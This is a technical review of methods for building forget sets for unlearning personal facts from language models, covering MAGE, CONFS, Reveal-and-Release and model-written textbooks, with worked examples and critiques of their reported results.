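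The type of question also seems to matter when researchers train a model to refuse. Training it to decline requests for opinions apparently does little to stop it from stating facts. Kim and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse RWKU-style questions about ten real people. For Donald Trump, these questions ask for judgements, such as which controversies most affected his public image. The model's score on RWKU's plain factual questions barely changed, from 0.521 to 0.525. When they instead trained it to refuse narrower questions from their own procedure, such as how many times Trump has been married, the score fell to 0.368.

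Jin and colleagues had also used refusal training, and in their experiment it cut LLaMA3's score on the plain questions from 76.4 to 13.4 out of 100. The questions they print are mostly factual, which may help explain the difference, although the models and training settings differ too. Three of the six questions printed for King ask about the same fictional town in Maine. Another asks which King novel was adapted into a 1986 film that starred Katharine Ross and was loosely based on *Richard III*, but no such film exists. Although the researchers replaced the model's answers with refusals, fabrications in the questions can still enter the forget set.

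### Reveal-and-Release

A fixed prompt tends to bring out the same few subjects, as both Ma and colleagues' slow rounds and the repeated questions about King suggest. Xie, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal and Release*, have a program search for better instructions. It scores each instruction by the text the model writes in response, using two measures:

- Relevance, $\tau$, is how strongly the text shows whatever the researchers want to remove. For toxic language, this is a toxicity score.
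- Diversity, $v$, is the Vendi score of the new text together with everything collected so far. It is roughly the number of distinct texts in the collection. Two identical texts score 1, two completely different ones score 2, and two with a similarity of 0.5 score about 1.75.

The program combines them in a weighted harmonic mean, where $\alpha$ sets the weight on diversity:

$$\text{score}=\left(\frac{\alpha}{v}+\frac{1-\alpha}{\tau}\right)^{-1}$$

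Trying every possible instruction would take too long, so a small neural network learns to predict each instruction's score. The search algorithm, NeuralUCB, favours instructions whose predicted score is high or still uncertain. After a number of trials, the target model writes a batch of text with the best instruction, and the program adds the batch to the collection. The search then starts again, with diversity measured against the larger collection.

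The formula may give diversity very little weight. Relevance can't exceed 1 in these tests, but the Vendi score can grow with the collection, and the published algorithm doesn't rescale either number. With $\alpha=0.5$ and a relevance of 0.8, raising diversity from 50 to 500 lifts the score only from 1.57 to 1.60. Keeping diversity at 50 and raising relevance to 0.9 lifts it to 1.77. The winning instructions for toxicity fit this pattern, since all three ask, in nearly the same words, for a response that is "toxic and insulting".

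Xie and colleagues finish drawing out what the model has stored about the target before they start deleting it. They then alternate between removing the target and repairing the damage. They train a forget module, a small set of adjustments to the parameters, on the collected text and subtract it from the model. This harms other abilities, so they train a retain module on examples of what the model should keep and add it. The repair brings back part of what they wanted to remove, so they must subtract again.

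The table shows one test where the model was meant to stop recognising people's names in a passage but still recognise organisations and other types of name. The weight is how strongly the researchers applied each module, and the scores are F1.

| Step | Weight | People | Organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Subtract forget module | 5 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Add retain module | 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
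| Subtract forget module | 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Add retain module | 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Subtract forget module | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Add retain module | 1.0 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Subtract forget module | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.52 |

The first subtraction damages both abilities about equally. By the last step, a light subtraction more than halves the score for people but barely lowers the score for organisations.

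The other two tests, also on LLaMA3 8B, involved removing toxic language and programming ability. On the prompts most likely to provoke toxic replies, the average toxicity score fell from 0.73 to 0.30. The share of programming problems the model solved fell from about two-thirds to 0.3%, while its accuracy on maths problems dropped from 74% to 65%.

Some of this success comes from the alternating steps, so Xie and colleagues also compared the sources of data using a single subtraction. With the score for people matched at about 0.25, the average score for the other types of name fell from 0.46 before deletion to 0.28 with the model's own data and 0.23 with an existing dataset. The model's own data did less harm, but both versions were destructive.

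Only the name-recognition test involves named entities, and it doesn't test what the model has stored about them, because the model only lists the people mentioned in a passage it is given. Xie and colleagues also skipped the instruction search in this test because their diversity score didn't apply. The toxicity and programming tests used the search but don't involve entities. So none of the three tests shows whether a better instruction would reveal more about a particular person.

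Applying the search to a person would also require a new measure of relevance. A program can score toxicity or test whether code works, but it can't tell from a sentence about Ingrid Solvane whether the model has stored the claim. If any sentence about Solvane counted as relevant, a fabrication would score as well as a stored fact. The diversity measure could make this worse, because once the model has listed the few facts it has stored, the easiest way to write something different is to make up claims.

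### Forget sets written by another model

A forget set can also come from a model other than the one being changed. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give GPT-4o-mini a keyword such as "biosecurity" and have it write a textbook. The model divides the subject into ten subdomains. For each subdomain, it lists 20 points at each of four levels, from elementary school to PhD, for 800 points in all. It then writes five chapters on each point, and the 20,000 longest sentences from these 4,000 chapters become the forget set.

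They tested these sets on biosecurity, cybersecurity and the Harry Potter novels. In one experiment, LLaMA3 8B's accuracy on a four-option Harry Potter quiz fell from 76% to 26%, about what guessing would give. With excerpts from the novels instead, it fell to 32%.

These sentences record what GPT-4o-mini can write about a subject, and nobody queried the target model to check whether it had stored any of them. That may not matter much for a broad subject. When Zhu and colleagues had the target models write their own textbooks on biosecurity and Harry Potter, Mistral 7B's sets worked as well as GPT-4o-mini's or better, but LLaMA3 did worse with its own biosecurity set. GPT-4o-mini and the target models have probably learned much of the same material from widely available text. The algorithm in these experiments also disrupts how the model internally represents a subject, so it depends less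 on an exact list of facts.

Obscure people are a harder case because two models may have learned different things about them. Suppose the target model has stored Solvane's birth year as 1964, while another model learned the correct year, 1961. A forget set written by the other model would contain 1961, which the target never stored, so unlearning it would leave 1964 in place.

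## Repeated recall arranged as a graph of associations

Questioning the target model avoids this mismatch, but a fixed prompt keeps producing answers about the same few subjects. In April 2026, Li and colleagues proposed using the model's answers to one prompt as cues for the next. Their procedure, MAGE (Memory-Graph Guided Erasure), needs only a person's name, plus a short description if several people share it.

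The aim is to spare people from submitting a list of the facts they want removed. Such a list can leak, and a dishonest requester could include facts about someone else or training examples that secretly damage the model. A provider can check a request more easily if it contains only a name.

### Counting mentions

The first prompt tells the model to recall information from its own knowledge and write five to ten "atomic statements" about the person. MAGE collects ten responses to it. A program extracts the items that each response mentions, such as places, dates and book titles, and gives each item $v$ a score:

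$$s(v)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[v\in\text{Entities}(y_i)]$$

Here $y_i$ is the $i$-th response, $N$ is 10, and the term inside the sum is 1 if the response mentions the item and 0 otherwise. The score is the share of responses that mention the item. Li and colleagues call it memorisation strength. They keep items that score at least 0.2 for the famous people in RWKU and at least 0.3 for TOFU's invented authors.

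Each item they keep becomes a cue. The next prompt gives the person's name and the item, and asks for short statements about how the two are related. After another ten responses, the items that pass the threshold become cues in turn, up to two steps from the person on RWKU and three on TOFU. The result is a graph in which arrows lead from each cue to the items it brought up. The weight of the arrow from $u$ to $v$ is

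$$w(u,v)=\frac{c(u,v)}{\sum_{v'}c(u,v')}$$

where $c(u,v)$ counts how often $v$ turns up in the responses to cue $u$. The weights of all the arrows leaving an item add up to 1.

Suppose a model has stored the birthplace of Ingrid Solvane, an invented novelist, along with an incorrect birth year and the title of her first novel, *The Herring Year*. Ten responses might give the following scores. For simplicity, only items that pass the 0.3 threshold count towards the weights.

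| Item | Responses | Score | Weight | Source of the item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 10 | 1.0 | 0.33 | Could be a guess from her name |
| Tromsø | 9 | 0.9 | 0.30 | Stored fact |
| 1964 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.27 | Stored fact, but false |
| Brage Prize | 3 | 0.3 | 0.10 | Fabrication |
| *The Herring Year* | 2 | 0.2 | – | Stored fact |
| Nobel Prize | 1 | 0.1 | – | Fabrication |

The score measures only how often the model mentions an item, so the threshold keeps a prize she never won and drops a novel the model has stored. The model might give the title every time when asked for her first novel, but it rarely mentions it unprompted.

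Selecting claims by how often the model mentions them also favors common associations. The Brage Prize is a well-known Norwegian literary award, so a model can easily attach it to any Norwegian novelist. Some inventions will also pass by chance. If there are 40 plausible inventions and each has a 10% chance of appearing in any given response, about three will reach the 0.3 threshold and ten or eleven will reach 0.2. A stored fact with the same 10% chance of appearing is no more likely to pass.

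The same error can also recur often across samples. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sampled 15 answers to each question and looked for wrong answers that never changed. On science questions, these steady errors didn't become rarer in larger models, although errors that varied between samples did. They also tested a detector that relies on such variation. Given one wrong answer and one right one, where guessing would be correct 50% of the time, it picked out the wrong one 82% to 92% of the time if the error varied, but only 36% to 54% of the time if it was steady.

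*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports that, in a medical case study, higher consistency went with greater vulnerability to clinician-confirmed mistakes. Counting how often a model mentions a claim doesn't distinguish an error it has stored from a guess it makes the same way each time.

### From links to question-answer pairs

MAGE chooses which parts of the graph to use by taking random walks that start from the person. The probability of moving from $u$ to $v$ is

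$$p(v\mid u)\propto w(u,v)\left(\frac{1}{1+\text{vis}(v)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $\text{vis}(v)$ is the number of earlier visits to $v$. The constant $\alpha$, which is 1 in the experiments, controls how strongly the walk avoids items it has already visited. In the example, the first walk has a 33% chance of going to Norway. If it does, Norway's weight is halved for the next walk, and the chances become 20% for Norway, 36% for Tromsø, 32% for 1964 and 12% for the Brage Prize.

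Li and colleagues want strongly recalled items to receive more of the training, and expect visits to be roughly proportional to strength. With $\alpha=1$, however, the penalty for earlier visits reduces the differences between items. If $f$ is an item's long-run share of first steps, then $f$ is proportional to $w/f$, and therefore to the square root of $w$. The Brage Prize's share therefore rises from 10% to about 16% over many walks.

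They then discard any path whose average weight is below 0.3. This rule favours paths through items with few onward links. If the cue "Brage Prize", a fabrication, leads only to Norway, that arrow has a weight of 1, and the path from Solvane through the prize to Norway averages 0.55 and is kept. If Tromsø, the stored birthplace, leads to four items equally often, each arrow has a weight of 0.25, and any path from Solvane through Tromsø to one of them averages 0.275 and is discarded.

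For each pair of neighbouring items on a surviving path, the model writes one sentence that connects both to the person. The prompt tells it to output "UNKNOWN" if it is not confident that the connection is real. For the Brage Prize and Norway, the sentence might be "Ingrid Solvane won the Brage Prize, one of Norway's leading literary awards." The model then turns the sentence into a question-answer pair.

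Li and colleagues describe these pairs in two incompatible ways. In the main text, the question gives a clue and the answer is the person's name. For example, the question asks which artist released "Blank Space" in 2014, and the answer is Taylor Swift. The prompt in the appendix requires the name to be in the question, so the Solvane pair would ask which award she won. Because the unlearning algorithm trains only on the answer, the first form makes the name less likely after a clue, while the second makes the fact less likely after the name.

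In either form, the frequency score applies to items, not claims. If four responses give 1964 as Solvane's birth year and four others give it as the year of her first novel, 1964 still scores 0.8. The model then writes the claim about 1964 once, and MAGE does not later check whether the claim is correct or whether the model would repeat it. The option to answer "UNKNOWN" is the only safeguard at this stage.

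MAGE also builds a set of neighbouring facts that the model should keep. It draws them from walks in the graph that start at strongly recalled items and never pass through the person. For Taylor Swift, one question-answer pair in this set has Ed Sheeran as its answer.

### Recovery and unlearning on TOFU

Li and colleagues compare MAGE with DirectQA, the method with repeated yes-or-no checks. They score both on the profile attributes that TOFU taught the model. The table in their main text doesn't name an author, but its scores are identical to those in the appendix for one author, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. These are the values behind the scores:

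| Attribute | Taught | DirectQA | MAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | Kuwait City, Kuwait | Kuwait City, Kuwait | Kuwait City |
| Gender | Male | – | – |
| Birth year | 1956 | – | 1956; 1931 |
| Genre | French literature | Arabic culture and Middle Eastern landscapes | French literature; literary fiction |
| Award | Prix Goncourt | – | Prix Goncourt |
| Parents' jobs | Florist; game developer | Florist; game developer; accountant | – |
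| Books | *Promise by the Seine*; *Le Petit Sultan*; *River of Jasmine*; *The Nightingale of Paris* | – | *Promise by the Seine*; *Le Petit Sultan*; *The Nightingale of Paris*; four wrong titles |

For this author, MAGE recovered seven of the 11 taught values and DirectQA recovered three. MAGE also listed six values that were not taught, so its precision was 0.54 (7/13), close to DirectQA's 0.60 (3/5). One author is too few to show how either method performs in general.

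The errors fit the way MAGE works. Two of the wrong titles, *The Parisian Promise* and *The Nightingale's Song*, closely resemble real ones. MAGE also returned two birth years because it never compares competing values. The jobs are probably missing because a program that extracts named items picks up "Prix Goncourt" more readily than an ordinary word such as "florist". Li and colleagues suggest that attributes of this kind may need more targeted prompts.

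They also used each method's pairs for unlearning on the smallest task that Maini and colleagues defined, which involves two authors and 40 questions. The model was Llama-2-7B-Chat, and they kept the number of training steps roughly equal. Each cell gives the results for the taught pairs, DirectQA and MAGE, in that order.

| Algorithm | Forget quality | Model utility |
|---|---|---|
| None (before unlearning) | 0.001 | 0.628 |
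| Gradient ascent | 0.165 / 0.029 / 0.054 | 0.331 / 0.578 / 0.516 |
| NPO | 0.165 / 0.054 / 0.097 | 0.295 / 0.574 / 0.395 |
| Gradient difference | 0.266 / 0.007 / 0.165 | 0.350 / 0.633 / 0.544 |
| KL minimisation | 0.054 / 0.054 / 0.097 | 0.594 / 0.569 / 0.536 |

MAGE has better forget quality than DirectQA with all four algorithms, but most of the differences are tiny. With 40 questions per model, the gap between distributions that determines the forget-quality p-value can change only in steps of 1/40. A gap of 13/40 gives a p-value of 0.029, 12/40 gives 0.054 and 10/40 gives 0.165. MAGE leads by one step with gradient ascent, NPO and KL minimisation. Its lead is clear only with gradient difference, where it is five steps.

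MAGE's pairs also damaged the model more than DirectQA's in every case. Under gradient ascent, a combined score for the other TOFU authors fell from 0.713 to 0.538 with DirectQA and to 0.445 with MAGE, so some of the extra forgetting may be general harm. The taught pairs lowered the same score the most, to 0.191, which shows that accurate pairs don't make gradient ascent precise.

Other measures are less favourable to MAGE, so which method caused more forgetting depends partly on the measure. After gradient ascent, the average probability of the taught answers was lower with MAGE (0.149) than with DirectQA (0.426), but the model's own answers matched the taught ones equally well (ROUGE scores of 0.450 and 0.452). On the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, the answers stayed closer to the taught ones with MAGE (0.546) than with DirectQA (0.434), even though MAGE again had the better forget quality.

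### Famous people

The difference between the methods is much larger on RWKU, where the model has far more to recall. Here Li and colleagues also compare MAGE with two forget sets written from Wikipedia. One, which they label RWKU, consists of questions that GPT-4 wrote from passages. The other is ELUDe, which Choi, Rim and colleagues (2024) introduced in *OPT-OUT*. To build it, they chose 20 people with some of the most-viewed Wikipedia pages, gave GPT-4o each page one paragraph at a time, and asked for as many question-answer pairs as possible. Removing duplicates left 15,651 pairs, or about 780 per person.

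Eight people appear in both RWKU and ELUDe. The table gives the average results for them on Llama-2-7B-Chat, out of 100. As before, a good result is a low score on the person and a high score on neighbouring facts.

| Forget set | Gradient ascent: the person | Gradient ascent: neighbouring facts | NPO: the person | NPO: neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before unlearning) | 67.8 | 69.0 | 67.8 | 69.0 |
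| RWKU questions | 59.6 | 63.8 | 64.0 | 65.1 |
| ELUDe | 57.0 | 65.4 | 36.9 | 45.3 |
| DirectQA | 67.5 | 66.7 | 68.4 | 67.9 |
| MAGE | 53.7 | 63.8 | 33.0 | 40.4 |

DirectQA's pairs barely affected what the model could answer about these people. MAGE's pairs produced the lowest scores on the person with both algorithms, and also with gradient difference. With KL minimisation, the RWKU questions did slightly better.

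Unlearning sometimes badly damaged the model's other knowledge. With NPO, MAGE cut the score on the person by about 35 points and on neighbouring facts by about 29. The model's TriviaQA score fell from 40.6 to 16.6, though its score on MMLU, a broad exam, barely changed. ELUDe's pairs did similar damage, so writing the pairs from an encyclopedia would not have prevented it. On another model, Phi-3 Mini, MAGE produced the lowest score on the person with gradient ascent and NPO but not with the other two algorithms.

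Li and colleagues had no list of what the model had stored about these people, so they used ELUDe as a stand-in. They extracted the items mentioned in each forget set and compared how often each item appeared. MAGE's frequencies had a cosine similarity of 0.86 to ELUDe's, the highest of any method. But the 50 most frequent items in each set had little overlap.

A high cosine similarity can come from very few shared items. If two sets each mention a singer's name 100 times and ten other items ten times each, and share only the name, their cosine similarity is still 0.91, although only one of the 21 distinct items is in both. The researchers describe no step that removes the person's own name, so the name could account for much of the 0.86. ELUDe is also an imperfect stand-in, because Choi and colleagues chose people whom models were likely to know well but describe no check of each pair against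 a model.

The graphs also differ from model to model. For Taylor Swift, those from Llama-2-7B-Chat, LLaMA3 8B and GPT-4o shared her birth date and the word "American" but little else. "Taylor Alison Swift" was prominent only in LLaMA3's graph. Li and colleagues sensibly conclude that each model needs its own forget set. But Llama-2 may have stored her full name even though it is absent from the graph, since the model may just use the shorter name in its answers.

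Building a graph took an average of 88 iterations for a famous person and 14 for an invented author. Each iteration can send the same prompt ten times, so the totals are roughly 880 and 140 queries. Writing a sentence and a question-answer pair for each link takes further calls. For a famous person, the researchers take 200 walks of up to five steps to match the size of ELUDe, and these can produce several hundred links. For an invented author, they take only 20 walks.

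### Mixing true and false pairs

Since MAGE doesn't check its pairs, some of them will be false. To test whether this matters, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 label every pair in MAGE's RWKU forget sets as correct or incorrect. They then built sets in which the share of correct pairs ranged from 0% to 100%, and used each for unlearning with gradient ascent. The results barely changed, and entirely false sets worked about as well as entirely true ones. They suggest that a pair's fit with the patterns the model has memorised may matter more than its accuracy.

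That may be right, but GPT-4 labeled the pairs by whether they are true, not by whether the model has stored them. So the experiment doesn't contradict Kim and colleagues' evidence that unlearning facts a model never learned harms its other knowledge.

Another possible explanation is the form of the pairs. If the answer is always the person's name, as in the main text, a false question trains the model on the same answer as a true one. For example, a question that dates "Blank Space" to 2012 still makes "Taylor Swift" less likely. Errors might matter more if the name were in the question and the fact in the answer, because the training would then target the wrong words.

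Unlearning can also be a weak test of what a forget set contains. In *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) hid random words in texts about hazardous subjects and found little change in unlearning until more than about 30% of the words were hidden. Rewriting the texts with a model also made little difference, as long as the meaning survived. In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (2025), randomly chosen parts of a forget set worked about as well as the whole. These experiments used broad bodies of text, where many passages probably carry the same information, so the results may not apply to a list of separate facts about one person.

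For people, the forget set's coverage does seem to matter. In the main RWKU experiments, Li and colleagues required each forget set to cover at least 90% of the items in the graph. When they relaxed this requirement, the model forgot less about the person, while its knowledge of neighbouring facts stayed about the same. However, coverage is measured against the graph, and a stored fact that the model rarely mentions, such as Solvane's first novel, may never enter it. A forget set could therefore cover the whole graph and still miss that fact.

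## Free recall, follow-up questions and a consistency filter

In September 2026, Kim and colleagues published CONFS (short for "confession to forget set"), a procedure that turns whatever a model recalls about a person into direct questions and has the model answer each one five more times. It tests whole question-answer pairs and drops those whose answers change too much. MAGE instead counts how often a model mentions an item, but a model that rarely mentions Ingrid Solvane's first novel may still give the title every time someone asks for it.

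### One claim from start to finish

The opening prompt identifies the person only by name and instructs the model to "recall everything you remember", including lesser-known details, without inventing anything. CONFS collects five lists of claims this way at a temperature of 0.7 and pools them, so a claim that appears in one list is treated the same as one that appears in all five.

Suppose one list about Solvane contains the claim "Her first novel was *The Herring Year*, a family saga." The model has stored the title but is guessing the genre. The claim then goes through these steps:

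1. GPT-4o, a separate model, rewrites the claim as a triple: (Ingrid Solvane, first novel, *The Herring Year*, a family saga).
2. The object of this triple contains two facts, so GPT-4o splits it into one triple for the title and one for the genre.
3. GPT-4o decides whether either object has a further attribute worth asking about. A novel has a publication year, so CONFS asks the target model for it, at a temperature of 0.2. The prompt tells the model to reply UNKNOWN if it doesn't know, which would end this line of questioning. Suppose the model replies "1991", although it has stored no year.
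4. GPT-4o writes one question for each simple fact and two for each follow-up answer, one asking for the new value and one asking for the original object.
5. The target model answers each question five times at a temperature of 0.7. A small language-inference model, trained to judge whether one text contradicts another, compares each new answer with the one under test and gives a score from 0 (no contradiction) to 1. CONFS keeps the pair if the average is below 0.7.

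With made-up scores, the four questions might fare like this:

| Question | Answer under test | Five new answers | Average score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the title of Ingrid Solvane's first novel? | *The Herring Year* | The same title five times | 0.01 | Kept |
| What is the genre of Ingrid Solvane's first novel? | Family saga | Crime, crime, memoir, family saga, crime | 0.77 | Dropped |
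| In what year did Ingrid Solvane publish *The Herring Year*? | 1991 | 1991, 1989, 1993, 1991, 1990 | 0.59 | Kept |
| Which novel did Ingrid Solvane publish in 1991? | *The Herring Year* | The same title five times | 0.01 | Kept |

The invented year passes the filter even though three of the five new answers contradict it. It also appears in the wording of the last question, where the filter cannot catch it. The model has stored the title of only one novel by Solvane and will give that title whatever year the question mentions.

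### How much contradiction the threshold allows

If a flat contradiction scores 1 and an agreement scores 0, three contradictions out of five average 0.6 and the pair passes. Four average 0.8 and the pair fails. An answer therefore needs to come up only twice in five new attempts. If the model gives it with probability $q$ each time, the chance of passing is

$$1-(1-q)^5-5q(1-q)^4$$

An answer that the model gives 90% of the time almost always passes, and one that it gives 10% of the time passes in 8% of cases. The problem is guesses with probabilities in between, such as those about Solvane's mother, whom the model calls a nurse, a librarian or a baker with probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. A temperature of 0.7 favours the more likely answers, which changes these probabilities to about 0.43, 0.35 and 0.22. "Nurse" then passes 71% of the time, "librarian" 58% and "baker" 30%.

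All three jobs might well appear in the five opening lists. CONFS would test each job in its own pair and never compare the surviving pairs with one another, so the final set could give Solvane's mother two or even three jobs.

In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) introduced this kind of scoring to find errors in longer texts. They had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style articles, mostly about people, and human annotators found only 27% of the 1,908 sentences fully accurate. Ranking the sentences by contradiction score to pick out the accurate ones gave an average precision of 66%, compared with 27% for a random ranking. The score therefore helps identify true sentences, but nobody has tested how well it identifies stored facts.

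CONFS also uses the score with only five samples at a temperature of 0.7, which will show less disagreement than the 20 samples at 1.0 that Manakul and colleagues compared with each sentence. Their results improved as they added samples, though by less and less.

Another weakness lies in the formula. Language-inference models usually choose between three verdicts: one text implies the other, contradicts it, or does neither. Manakul and colleagues ignore the neutral verdict and calculate

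$$P(\text{contradiction})=\frac{e^{z_c}}{e^{z_e}+e^{z_c}}$$

where $z_c$ and $z_e$ are the model's raw scores for contradiction and implication. If an answer is simply unrelated to the one under test, both raw scores may be low and about equal, and the result will be close to 0.5. A target model that replied "I'm not sure" five times could in principle average 0.5 and have its original guess kept.

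### What the sets recover

Kim and colleagues measured recovery on 20 TOFU authors, using the model that had learned 20 question-answer pairs about each. They compared CONFS with the open-ended RWKU-style questions and with plain free recall, in which a single prompt asks for as many question-answer pairs as possible and lists the subjects to cover, from birthplace to hobbies.

| Constructed set | Pairs | Recall | Precision | F1 |
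|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain free recall | 392 | 0.177 | 0.094 | 0.123 |
| RWKU-style | 4,000 | 0.158 | 0.258 | 0.195 |
| CONFS, no follow-ups or filter | 634 | 0.345 | 0.178 | 0.235 |
| CONFS, follow-ups but no filter | 757 | 0.375 | 0.227 | 0.283 |
| Full CONFS, threshold 0.5 | 253 | 0.349 | 0.464 | 0.398 |
| Full CONFS, threshold 0.7 | 300 | 0.378 | 0.430 | 0.402 |
| Full CONFS, threshold 0.9 | 390 | 0.378 | 0.382 | 0.380 |

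Plain free recall has the worst precision, probably in part because its prompt includes a request for hobbies, family and education. The model is likely to supply some, despite instructions in the same prompt not to guess. The CONFS prompt also includes instructions not to guess, but without the filter, over three-quarters of the pairs still match nothing the model was taught.

The RWKU-style questions produce many repeats. About 1,030 of the 4,000 pairs match a taught pair, but they cover only 63 of the 400 taught pairs, so each recovered pair appears about 16 times on average.

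Follow-up questions raise recall from 0.345 to 0.375, a gain of 12 taught pairs, or fewer than one per author. They add 123 pairs to the set and about 59 to the number that match. Many of the new matches are probably repeats, because half of the follow-up questions ask for an object that CONFS already has. Kim and colleagues report only one result for each set, and the opening lists are random, so some of the gain could be luck.

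The filter has a much larger effect. At a threshold of 0.7, it cuts the set from 757 pairs to 300 and raises precision from 0.227 to 0.430. These figures imply that it keeps about 129 of 172 matching pairs (75%) and 171 of 585 non-matching pairs (29%). By the formula above, an answer that the model gives about a fifth of the time passes the filter 29% of the time, so most of the non-matching answers must be quite unstable.

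Recall stays about the same (it rises by 0.003), which suggests that the 43 matching pairs lost were mostly duplicates. A filter can't add facts, so the small rise probably comes from the scoring, which compares each taught pair with only the three most similar pairs in the set. Removing a near miss can move a correct pair into the top three.

Most of CONFS's gain in precision over the other sets comes from this filter. Before filtering, CONFS is less precise than the RWKU-style questions. Kim and colleagues did not apply the filter to the other two sets, so it is unclear how much the triples and follow-ups add to plain free recall with the same filter. They also did not score DirectQA or MAGE this way.

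### Why strict matching understates coverage

A recall of 0.378 leaves about 249 taught pairs unrecovered. Kim and colleagues checked these by hand and found that, in more than half, at least one part of the taught answer appears in the constructed set. These partial matches don't count toward recall because CONFS splits up facts that TOFU often puts into one sentence. If they counted in full, recall would be about 0.69 or higher.

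Their examples show that that would be too generous. The model was taught that the author Rajeev Majumdar was born in Dhaka, Bangladesh. CONFS recovered "Dhaka" as the city where he is "located" and "Bangladesh" as the country "associated with" him. Another author, Behrouz Rohani, was born in Tehran, but in the constructed pair he lives there. These pairs fail partly because the facts were split and partly because they no longer identify the places as birthplaces. The true recall is somewhere between the two figures.

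Strict matching lowers precision for the same reason. A pair that gives only "Dhaka" counts as a mismatch even if it reflects something the model has stored.

### The outside models in the procedure

GPT-4o uses its own general knowledge when it decides, for example, that a novel has a publication year, and these decisions determine which follow-up questions the target model gets. Kim and colleagues nevertheless describe the procedure as grounded solely in the target model, with GPT-4o only restructuring that model's claims. The prompts forbid GPT-4o from adding information, and every value in the final pairs is supposed to come from the target model.

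The TOFU results are weak evidence on whether GPT-4o adds outside facts, since it presumably has none to add about invented authors. Suppose instead that the target model has stored the wrong birth year for a famous person, and GPT-4o corrects it while writing the triple. The target model would then contradict the corrected year in all five new answers, and the filter would drop the pair. That would remove the outside fact, but also the stored error, which Kim and colleagues specifically want to include.

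Leading questions are harder to catch. One question CONFS produced about Donald Trump was which trade agreement replaced NAFTA during his presidency. A model could answer this consistently from what it has stored about the agreement, even if it would never have mentioned the agreement in connection with Trump.

To test whether the procedure depends on GPT-4o, the researchers replaced it with two much smaller open-weight models. F1 fell only slightly, from 0.402 to 0.382 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and to 0.373 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The structuring therefore doesn't require a very knowledgeable model, which makes outside facts a less likely explanation for the TOFU scores. However, both replacements are outside models, and the target model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, never structured its own claims. The researchers also ran this test only on TOFU, where outside facts were the smallest concern.

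The choice of model affects the wording. For an author named Hsiao Yun-Hwa, GPT-4o generated a question about her occupation with the answer "author", while the Llama model generated one about what she was "doing" with the answer "writing".

### Harm from facts the model never stored

More than half of the pairs in the best CONFS set don't match a taught fact, so it matters what happens when someone trains a model to forget something it never knew. Kim and colleagues' controlled split, which imitates low recall and low precision, shows when the damage begins. They taught the model ten of the split's 15 facts per author. The smaller forget set contains five of those ten, and the larger one adds the five untaught facts. The table shows the average probability of the correct answers during gradient ascent, with the smaller set first in each column and the larger set second.

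| Training steps | Taught facts to be forgotten | Facts about other authors |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.921 / 0.983 | 0.991 / 0.981 |
| 24 | 0.650 / 0.623 | 0.888 / 0.744 |
| 36 | 0.442 / 0.410 | 0.749 / 0.485 |
| 60 | 0.312 / 0.292 | 0.658 / 0.412 |

From step 24 onwards, the two sets produce similar forgetting, but the larger one does far more damage to what the model knows about other authors. The taught facts left out of the forget set also end up lower with the larger set, at 0.382 compared with 0.624, so part of the forgetting it produces may be general damage. For real authors, the average probability of the correct answer fell from 0.058 to 0.004 with the larger set and barely changed with the smaller one. The model's actual answers about them were affected much less, with final ROUGE scores of 0.750 and 0.776.

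Kim and colleagues explain the damage by comparing gradients. The gradient of a set of answers is a list of numbers, one for each parameter, showing how a small change in that parameter would affect the loss. The loss is high when the answers are improbable. Gradient ascent moves the parameters a small distance $\eta$ along the gradient of the forget set, $g_F$. The effect on the loss for some other set $D$ is approximately

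$$\Delta L(D)\approx\eta\,\langle g_F,g_D\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. If the inner product is large and positive, raising the loss on the forget set also raises the loss on $D$. If it is near zero, the loss on $D$ is mostly unaffected.

The forget set's gradient is an average over its members, so the researchers could separate the damage from taught and untaught facts. With five of each per author, the effect on the other authors is

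$$\Delta L(\text{others})\approx\frac{\eta}{2}\langle g_{\text{taught}},g_{\text{others}}\rangle+\frac{\eta}{2}\langle g_{\text{untaught}},g_{\text{others}}\rangle$$

The untaught term was much larger throughout training. Kim and colleagues think the gradient for a stored fact mainly affects what the model knows about that one author, while an untaught fact has nothing specific to remove, so its gradient changes parameters that the model uses for answers about everyone.

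An inner product depends on the lengths of the two gradients as well as their directions, and length probably contributes here. For a one-token answer with probability $p$, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's raw score has size $1-p$. This is 0.005 for a stored answer with probability 0.995 and 0.8 for an unstored answer with probability 0.2, so the unstored answer's gradient is 160 times as large at the start. Unstored answers are often improbable from the beginning, and *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) identifies a related problem in which gradient ascent increasingly concentrates on answers that have already become improbable.

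The formula also holds only for a single small step, although the researchers recalculated it at every step. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) likewise analyses one update at a time and proves that, beyond a certain point, no update can achieve the required forgetting without harming retained knowledge. This is obvious when the forget set and the retained facts are the same.

The main gap in the controlled experiment is that it has no forget set with five extra *stored* facts per author. The more damaging set was twice as large as the other, so a set of the same size containing only taught facts would have been a fairer comparison. The gradient results make it unlikely that size explains all of the extra damage, but they don't measure its effect.

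### The same measurements on the full sets

Kim and colleagues then applied these measurements to the three constructed sets. In the table below, the cosine measures how closely the gradient of the facts outside the taught set matches the direction of the gradient for other authors, regardless of length. Loss on the other authors started at 0.45, and the table shows how much it rose. The last two columns come from the main gradient-ascent experiment, where both probabilities started at about 0.99.

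| Forget set | Facts outside the taught set | Cosine | Rise in loss | Probability of taught answers | Probability for other authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain free recall | 91% | 0.84 | 3.53 | 0.540 | 0.527 |
| RWKU-style | 68% | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.385 | 0.368 |
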